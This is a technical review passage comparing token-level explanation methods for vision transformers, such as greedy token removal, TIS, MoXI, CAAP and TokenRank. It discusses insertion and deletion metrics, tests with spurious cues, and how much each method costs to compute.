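Token influence does best in every comparison, and with more than 26,000 images the differences are far too large to be chance. But its result in the first row was guaranteed, because the method picks the token whose removal has the largest effect and the test then measures that effect. The rows with more tokens are better evidence, because 20 tokens that each have a large effect when removed alone won't necessarily have a large effect when removed together.

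Removing the first token lowered the supervised model's confidence by 0.06, and removing the last ten of the 20 lowered it by only 0.06 in total. The polyp curves had the opposite shape, with small drops at first and large ones later. Repeated scoring may explain the difference, since a greedy search can find tokens that become important as others are removed, but so could the studies' different images, numbers of classes and starting confidence.

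A direct test would add greedy removal to the table as a third ranking. Its first row would match the one for token influence, since both methods start with the same token if they use signed scores. With two tokens, greedy removal can't do worse, because the fixed ranking's second token is one of the candidates it tries. From the third token on, it could in principle fall behind, since it never revises its earlier choices. If the supervised model's drop after 20 deletions were 0.21 instead of 0.20, repeated scoring would hardly be worth the extra computation, but a drop of 0.60 would mean that scores from single removals miss most of what the model depends on. On a random sample of 1,000 images, the test would take 3.7 million forward passes per model, fewer than the 5.2 million that one model needed for the influence maps of the correctly classified images.

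The existing maps allow a partial check without new computation. One could add up the separate scores of the 20 tokens and compare the sum with the drop from deleting them together. A joint drop well above the sum would suggest redundancy among these tokens, but saturation can have the same effect, so comparing margins would be better. This check misses tokens that don't reach the top 20, such as those of the bird's reflection.

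The table doesn't include the number of changed predictions either. An average drop of 0.20 could mean that the model lost a little confidence on most images or nearly all of it on a fifth of them. The table therefore can't show how large a removal set would be on ImageNet.

### Agreement with other measures

As a further check, Kang and colleagues took 4,375 images from 20 classes for which people had already marked the core features, the parts that belong to the class. They added random noise to the core region, then to everything else, and divided the second drop in confidence by the first to get what they call the noise spuriosity index. Two indices agree on an image if both are above 1 or neither is.

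The noise index agreed with A-TSI on 59.5% of images for the supervised model, 79.5% for DINO and 65.8% for MAE. Its agreement with M-TSI was 62.9%, 77.3% and 67.0%, respectively. Kang and colleagues call this broadly consistent, but they don't report how much agreement to expect by chance. If A-TSI were above 1 for 15% of the images and the noise index for 35%, the two would agree on about 60% of images even if they were unrelated, because both would usually be below 1. DINO's higher figure needs the same comparison.

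The noise index is an imperfect reference. It compares whole regions, so a large background counts for more than it does in A-TSI, which uses the average per token. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that earlier studies found no significant difference in classification performance between adding noise to core features and adding it to spurious ones.

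Kang and colleagues also recalculated both indices from other heat maps, to see whether a method that needs less computation could replace the 196 removals. With Grad-CAM, the correlation with the original M-TSI on correctly classified images was between 0.20 and 0.33, and for A-TSI it was below 0.1 in every model. With the class token's attention in the last layer, the correlation for A-TSI was 0.81 in DINO but only 0.33 in MAE and 0.23 in the supervised model. Attention is therefore a possible substitute for the removals in DINO but a poor one in the other two models. These correlations compare the indices, not the maps themselves, and a few images with extreme ratios can strongly affect them. They also can't establish which method is right when two disagree.

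Attention maps did better as a replacement for the bounding boxes. Kang and colleagues treated the tokens with the most attention as the object, tried five sizes for this group, and reported the best result, a correlation of 0.68 to 0.84 between A-TSI and the version based on boxes. But attention maps are likely to fail as a replacement in the cases that matter most. If the model attends strongly to a watermark, the watermark becomes part of the "object", and the index goes down when it should go up.

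### Known spurious cues

None of these checks uses a model known to rely on a spurious cue, although suitable images were available. Neuhaus and colleagues identified 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet classes and collected photographs that show only the feature. For example, four ImageNet models label pictures of a bird feeder "hummingbird" though they contain no hummingbird. On such a picture, an influence map for "hummingbird" should highlight the feeder.

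Watermarks offer even more control, because researchers can add them to any image. *SwordBench* (2026) uses pairs of a class and a watermark text for which the text clearly lowers accuracy. It reports these results mainly for models trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, because DINOv2, a successor to DINO, does not seem to learn to use text as a hint. A test of influence maps must therefore first check whether the model relies on the watermark, because if it doesn't, a map that shows no influence from the watermark is correct.

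In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on gradient-based explanations. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The explanations could reveal a visible tag when the researchers knew what to look for, but they were less effective for blur. They also gave false alarms, highlighting the signal in normal models that didn't rely on it. Removal scores may do better because they measure an actual change in the output, but finding their false alarm rate would require the same test on normal models.

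Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models using explanations. Participants who had not been told about the spurious signal failed to detect it with any of the methods. A-TSI and M-TSI have an advantage here because they flag influence outside the box even if nobody has guessed the cue. But they count a watermark printed across the object as part of the object, and they cannot register a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as lighting.

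## Comparative tests against other token-level explanations

Researchers usually compare explanation methods with two curves, both based on ranking an image's patches from most to least important. For the deletion curve, they remove the patches in that order and record the model's confidence after each removal. A good ranking makes the confidence fall early, so a smaller area under the curve (AUC) is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and shows how the confidence rises as the patches return in the same order, and a larger area is better. Many papers subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

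For example, in the earlier image, patches x and y carry the same evidence and z carries almost none. Each curve has four points, and its area is the average height of the three line segments between them.

| Order of patches | Deletion curve | Deletion area | Insertion curve | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z, x, y | 0.95, 0.94, 0.94, 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.57 |
| x, y, z | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.19, 0.94, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.82 |

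Greedy token removal produces the first order. Shapley values produce the second, which is better on both curves.

### Why a low deletion score proves little

In each round, greedy token removal picks the patch that gives the lowest possible next point on the deletion curve. If the test removes patches in the same way as the search, the first point is no higher than any other ranking's. Redundancy can make later points higher than another ranking's, as in the example, but the curve will usually be low.

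A low deletion area is circular evidence for the explanation, because it shows that the search was good at lowering the confidence, which is all it was designed to do. For example, if removing a sink token over plain sky causes a large drop in confidence, selecting that token improves the search's deletion score.

Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* (2023), give an example of how the deletion metric can mislead. They compared their own method, TIS, with Integrated Gradients, which scores single pixels by averaging gradients between a plain image and the photograph. On a picture of a jacamar, a tropical bird, Integrated Gradients had the better deletion score, even though the pixels it deleted were scattered all over the image and left the bird easy to recognise, while the deletions made by TIS covered the bird.

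Classifiers can rely on scattered pixels, so a person's ability to still see the bird doesn't show what the model used. The insertion scores are more informative. Over 5,000 images, with the average colour as the fill, Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 0.19 on ViT-B, the lowest of eleven methods, so restoring its top-ranked pixels did little to bring the prediction back. But with blur as the fill, the same method had the highest insertion area, 0.69.

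Optimising for a metric doesn't guarantee a good score on it. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested MDA, a method that optimises its maps directly for insertion and deletion. On one large vision transformer, MDA's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by only 5 points out of 100, compared with 21 for Grad-CAM. The paper doesn't explain this result. Perhaps the fill or the step size differed between the optimisation and the test. If so, the advantage a method gets from being tested on the metric it optimises is fairly narrow, and researchers can reduce it by removing patches differently in the search and the test.

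### Tests that greedy removal does not optimise

Insertion is the easiest of these tests to run. Greedy token removal never measures the model's confidence when only a few patches are present, so a good insertion score is independent evidence. A poor score doesn't prove that the removal set is wrong, because patches can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. Insertion is circular for a method that chooses its patches by inserting them, just as deletion is for greedy removal.

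In a test with planted cues, the researchers know which part of the image the model relies on and count how often a method finds it. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) built such a test for redundancy in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*. They arranged four handwritten digits in a two-by-two grid and trained a convolutional network to add the digits, counting repeats once. In each of the 10,000 test images, the largest digit appeared twice.

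Suppose the digits are 7, 7, 4 and 3, so the answer is 7 + 4 + 3 = 14. A ranking that scores each digit separately puts both 7s first, although the second adds nothing to the sum. A ranking that takes the first 7 into account continues with 4 and then 3. Rankings that account for the digits already chosen led to higher accuracy when two or three digits were visible.

Sumiyasu and colleagues ran this test only for insertion. If the score were the sum of the distinct digits in view, removing one 7 from the complete grid would not change it. Greedy deletion would therefore remove 4 first, then 3, and only then the 7s, even though 7 contributes most to the answer.

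A third check is stability, which one can test by training several copies of the model with different random seeds and comparing their removal sets. Repeating the search on the same model reveals little, because greedy token removal is deterministic apart from ties. But the copies can rely on different parts of an image, as Carter and colleagues found with pixels, so disagreement doesn't prove that the explanations are wrong.

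A fairer test is to add a little noise to the image and explain the same model again. Englebert and colleagues ran this test on their eleven methods with ViT-B. On their scale, where 0 means the map doesn't change, TIS scored 0.16, Integrated Gradients 0.89 and RISE, which averages the results of random masks, 0.01. A map that didn't depend on the model at all would score 0, so stability is useful only alongside other tests. Kang and colleagues report no stability test for Token Insight. Near-ties between patches could make its removal sets sensitive to noise.

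### Three related methods

TIS runs the model on many subsets of the tokens. MoXI, by Sumiyasu and colleagues, adds or removes patches greedily. CAAP, by Izadi and colleagues, copies a patch's internal activations into a blank image. The table shows how the researchers tested each method and how much computation one explanation takes.

| Method | Models | ImageNet images | Methods compared | Forward passes per explanation |
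|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | ViT-B, DeiT-B | 5,000 | 10 | 1,025, nearly all with half of the tokens |
| MoXI | ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 4, plus a simpler version of MoXI | 1,161 for a typical insertion, 1,915 for a typical deletion |
| CAAP | Large versions of ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DeiT3 | 500 | 10 | 2, one of them with many extra class tokens |

The MoXI figures are for 6 insertions and 10 deletions, the medians in a timing run on 100 images with ViT-T.

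### TIS: running the model on half of the tokens

Like greedy token removal, TIS removes tokens at the input, but it removes 98 of the 196 at once. To choose them, it first runs the model on the complete image and collects the activations from all twelve layers, which gives 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers for each token. Each number, taken across the 196 tokens, forms a rough map of the image. A clustering algorithm condenses the 9,216 maps into 1,024. For each of the 1,024 maps, TIS keeps the 98 tokens with the highest values and runs the model on them.

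A token's score is the average confidence over the subsets that contain it:

$$\text{TIS}_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j M_{ij}}{\sum_j M_{ij}}$$

where $w_j$ is the confidence for subset $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is 1 if the subset contains token $i$ and 0 otherwise. If a token is in three subsets with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its score is 0.7. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* also scores tokens by averaging over subsets, but it draws them at random and keeps only about a tenth of the tokens.

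This approach handles redundancy better than leave-one-out scores. In the example with x, y and z, every subset that contains x or y has a high confidence, so both get high scores. But the scores don't show that x and y are interchangeable, or that removing both would change the prediction.

The table shows part of the results for ViT-B. Attention rollout is a method that multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

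| Method | Insertion, average colour | Deletion, average colour | Insertion, blur | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| RISE | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Attention rollout | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

With the average colour, TIS had the largest gap between insertion and deletion, 0.42, and the next best method reached 0.33. The two figures were the same on DeiT-B. The comparison with RISE is the most relevant here because RISE masks parts of the image, whereas TIS removes tokens. TIS did better with about a quarter as many forward passes. However, TIS also chooses its subsets from the model's own activations, so the results can't show how much of the gain comes from removing tokens instead of masking. Englebert and colleagues report good results with as few as 128 subsets.

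They also noticed a problem with explaining a class the model has rejected. One photograph was labeled "kite" (the bird of prey), but the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, while the map for "kite" highlighted the background. When they removed the softmax, the map for "kite" also covered the bird, but the maps became less specific to each class. Token scores for the true class of a misclassified image, as in Kang and colleagues' ImageNet study, may have the same problem.

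### MoXI: from game theory back to greedy search

MoXI stands for "Model eXplanation by Interactions". An interaction measures how much two patches contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. Like Shapley values, exact interactions require the average over every possible set of other patches, which is far too many forward passes. Sumiyasu and colleagues therefore drop the average and keep only the case in which no other patches are present. They call this the self-context version. If $f(S)$ is the confidence when the model receives only the patches in $S$, then

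$$\phi(b) = f(\{b\}) - f(\varnothing), \qquad I(a,b) = f(\{a,b\}) - f(\{a\}) - f(\{b\}) + f(\varnothing)$$

Suppose MoXI has already selected patch $a$. It then picks the patch $b$ with the largest sum of the two terms, but most of that sum cancels:

$$\phi(b) + I(a,b) = f(\{a,b\}) - f(\{a\})$$

Since $f(\{a\})$ is the same for every candidate, the best patch is the one that gives the highest confidence together with $a$. The same holds in later rounds, so the game-theoretic method reduces to a greedy search that starts from an empty image and repeatedly adds the patch that gives the highest confidence. Sumiyasu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm "seems trivial in hindsight".

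The two terms still help explain why the search avoids duplicates. In the example, once x is in the image, y has a Shapley term of 0.75 and an interaction of −0.75, so it adds nothing. Patch z has a Shapley term of 0.01 and an interaction of 0, so MoXI adds z before y.

The deletion version of MoXI starts from the complete image and chooses each patch to remove by the same rule as Token Insight. For its maps, it also stops when the model misclassifies the image. In vision transformers, MoXI also drops the patch's token after the embedding step instead of painting over the patch. Sumiyasu and colleagues define the score as the log-odds of the class in one place and as the confidence in another, but both definitions lead to the same choice of patch.

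Greedy token removal for vision transformers existed before January 2025. Kang and colleagues added its application to medical images and the comparison of pretraining methods. MoXI's deletion results are the best available evidence of how Token Insight would perform on everyday photographs.

On ViT-T, the model classified 90% of the images correctly when it received only the 4% of patches that MoXI inserted first, which is about eight patches. With the same number of patches, accuracy was 25% for sampled Shapley values, 4% for attention rollout and 2% for Grad-CAM. In the deletion test, after 10% of the patches were removed, accuracy was 16% when MoXI chose the patches and about 79% when Grad-CAM or attention rollout did.

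These comparisons give MoXI an advantage because it runs separate searches for insertion and deletion, each aimed at the curve being tested, while Grad-CAM, attention rollout and Shapley values have to use a single ranking for both. The size of the gap is still informative, because changing most predictions takes only about 20 well-chosen patches, and neither Grad-CAM nor attention rollout finds them.

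A fairer comparison is with the simpler version of MoXI, which leaves out the interactions. For deletion, this should amount to ranking the patches once by their leave-one-out scores. In the example maps, that ranking covered large parts of the image before the prediction changed, while the greedy search stayed mostly on the object. This suggests that repeated scoring matters on photographs. Kang and colleagues' table of Grad-CAM and token influence on ImageNet lacks this comparison. But the test used very small models, and curves that favour the greedy search by design.

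Sumiyasu and colleagues also ran a less circular test. They kept the deletion order but damaged the patches with noise, fog and other common corruptions instead of removing them. Accuracy again fell fastest with MoXI's order, so the selected patches matter even when their tokens stay in the sequence. The exception was adversarial noise, which is designed to fool the model and lowered accuracy slightly faster with attention rollout's order.

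### Why insertion and deletion maps differ

In one example from Sumiyasu and colleagues, a duck swims on the sea. The insertion map includes patches of both the duck and the water, but the deletion map covers only the duck.

The insertion and deletion maps can differ and both be correct, because insertion searches for a small set of patches that is sufficient for the prediction, while deletion searches for a necessary set. After insertion has added the first few patches of the duck, another one may be redundant, so a patch of water can raise the confidence more. In deletion, removing water hardly lowers the confidence as long as most of the duck is visible, so the search keeps removing parts of the duck until too little evidence is left.

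The insertion map also has a weakness. With a thousand classes, the correct class can rank first while its confidence is still very low, and adding more patches can make the prediction switch between several classes. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest adding patches until the confidence passes a chosen threshold. Without one, the set is sufficient only in the sense that no other class ranks higher.

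### CAAP: copying activations into a blank image

Izadi and colleagues object that deletion underrates redundant evidence. This objection is strong against leave-one-out scores but applies only partly to greedy token removal. Greedy removal rescores the remaining copies of the evidence after one is removed, but nothing in the method favors removing the first copy early.

CAAP uses activation patching instead. It works as follows:

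1. Run the model on the photograph and on a plain white image, and store the activations of both.
2. For one patch, take the stored activations of the white image and replace those at the patch's position with the ones from the photograph. Do this from the first layer to about two-thirds of the way through the network.
3. Let the class token gather information from this mixture, and record the resulting confidence in the class.
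4. Repeat this for every patch.

By default, CAAP copies a three-by-three block of patches around the one it is scoring, because a single patch often carries too little information to affect the prediction.

CAAP tests each patch in an image without the others, so redundant patches no longer mask one another's effects. This is similar to inserting one patch into a blank image, except that the copied activations already include information the patch's token received from the rest of the photograph.

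To see whether this matters, Izadi and colleagues also tested single insertions and single deletions in the input image, using blocks of the same size. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, in points out of 100. For single insertion, the paper's printed differences don't match its insertion and deletion figures, so the table uses differences recalculated from those figures.

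| Model | Single deletion | Single insertion | CAAP | Best of the ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 30.8 | 22.8 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 12.0 | 31.5 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 20.4 | 29.6 | 37.0 | 28.5 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 18.8 | 31.2 | 33.3 | 35.8 |

Single deletion came last of these methods on every model, which supports the objection about redundancy. It did badly even on the deletion curve. On ViT-L/16, its deletion area was 58.9, compared with 42.7 for CAAP, so the advantage of choosing patches by deletion did not last beyond the first few steps. Izadi and colleagues did not test a search that rescores the patches after each deletion, so the table can't show how much of this gap greedy token removal would close.

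CAAP did best on three of the four models. On DeiT3, the gradient method Libra IxG+ beat CAAP, which was only about two points ahead of single insertion. On convolutional networks, single deletion clearly beat single insertion and came close to CAAP, so deletion may be weak only on vision transformers.

A high CAAP score shows that the activations at a position support the class, but not that the model needed the pixels there. By two-thirds of the way through the network, a background token may hold information about the object, as Shi and colleagues found for final-layer tokens. Izadi and colleagues stop before the last third to limit this mixing, and they chose the cutoff partly by comparing insertion and deletion scores at different depths. The patch with the highest score lay on the labelled object in 73% of images for ViT-L/16 and 83% for DeiT3, but only 41% for DINOv2. The low figure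 for DINOv2 could mean that the model stores information about the object in background tokens, or that it uses the background itself.

CAAP's main practical advantage is that it takes little compute. The stored activations don't change from one patch to the next, so a single pass can test all the patches, using a separate class token for each, with the same results as one pass per patch. Greedy token removal can't do this, because removing a token at the input changes the activations of all the others.

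### No direct comparison with Token Insight

A search of preprints by name found no paper that compares Token Insight with another explanation method. Izadi and colleagues cite TIS but don't test it, and they don't include MoXI or Token Insight.

The published scores can't fill this gap because the studies used different tests and models. Englebert and colleagues measured confidence with four kinds of fill, Sumiyasu and colleagues measured accuracy after dropping patches, and Izadi and colleagues used a constant value for deletion and blur for insertion. The TIS and MoXI results, from 2023 and 2024, compare those methods with others available at the time on small and medium-sized networks. The 2026 results cover larger and newer models but don't show whether TIS or MoXI would still do well on them.

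MoXI's deletion version follows the same rule as Token Insight, so MoXI's published code would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could run it on the same images and models as TIS and CAAP, then compare all three methods on insertion curves and planted cues.

### Grouped deletion in vision-language models

Deleting one token at a time takes even more computation in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the response to be explained includes the model's written reasoning and can be up to 2,048 tokens long. Every forward pass processes the image, the question and the response.

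For this reason, Yuan and colleagues delete tokens in groups when they test explanations. They rank the tokens, divide them into at most 20 groups of about equal size, and delete one group after another, starting with the highest-ranked. This takes at most 21 forward passes, including one for the complete input. After each step they measure how likely the model is to produce its original response. They blur image regions and replace words from the question with a placeholder, rather than removing either from the sequence.

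With 196 image tokens, each group would have about ten, so the test can't distinguish a method that ranks the crucial patch first from one that ranks it tenth. Yuan and colleagues also replace every point on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far. If the likelihood falls to 0.6 and then rises to 0.8, the curve stays at 0.6, which hides cases where removing a patch raises the likelihood. These simplifications are reasonable for comparing average scores, but they would be a problem for finding a small removal set.

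The grouping is part of the test, not of the explanation method, VTRACE. VTRACE uses a single pass to estimate how much each token contributes to every later one, then adds up the contributions along all direct and indirect paths from the input to the response. It uses three more passes, with the image, the question or both blanked out, to set the balance between image and text. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions, 51st with the strongest indirect path, and second with all the paths together.

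VTRACE improved the average insertion area by 6.8% and the deletion area by 9.3% over earlier methods on six sets of visual questions, with only image tokens deleted or restored. The main tests compared it with seven other methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the seven was a greedy search. Greedy search can take thousands of model passes per explanation, so it is practical for a few important examples but not for a whole benchmark.

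### TokenRank: a ranking from one attention matrix

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, propose a ranking that needs only one forward pass. Since each row of an attention matrix $A$ sums to 1, one can treat the weight $A_{ij}$ as the probability of moving from token $i$ to token $j$. TokenRank is the share of time that a random walk with these probabilities spends on each token in the long run:

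$$v^{\top} A = v^{\top}$$

TokenRank ranks tokens the way Google's PageRank ranks web pages. Like PageRank, it adds a small chance of jumping to any token, which guarantees a single solution.

This can rank tokens differently from adding up the attention each one receives. Suppose three tokens have the attention rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The first token receives the most direct attention, 0.47 on average, compared with 0.43 for the second. But the first gives most of its attention to the second, and in the long run the walk spends 52% of its time on the second token and 38% on the first.

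TokenRank does not use the predicted class, so it gives the same ranking for "goldfinch" and "canary". It also covers only one attention matrix, whereas ViT-B/16 has 144. A sink token could rank highly because many others attend to it, even if its patch shows plain sky. Erel and colleagues distinguish their work from methods that explain a model's output by its input, and they use TokenRank mainly to segment and generate images. TokenRank could at most provide a shortlist of patches for greedy token removal, and researchers would first have to check how often that list omits a patch whose removal changes the prediction.
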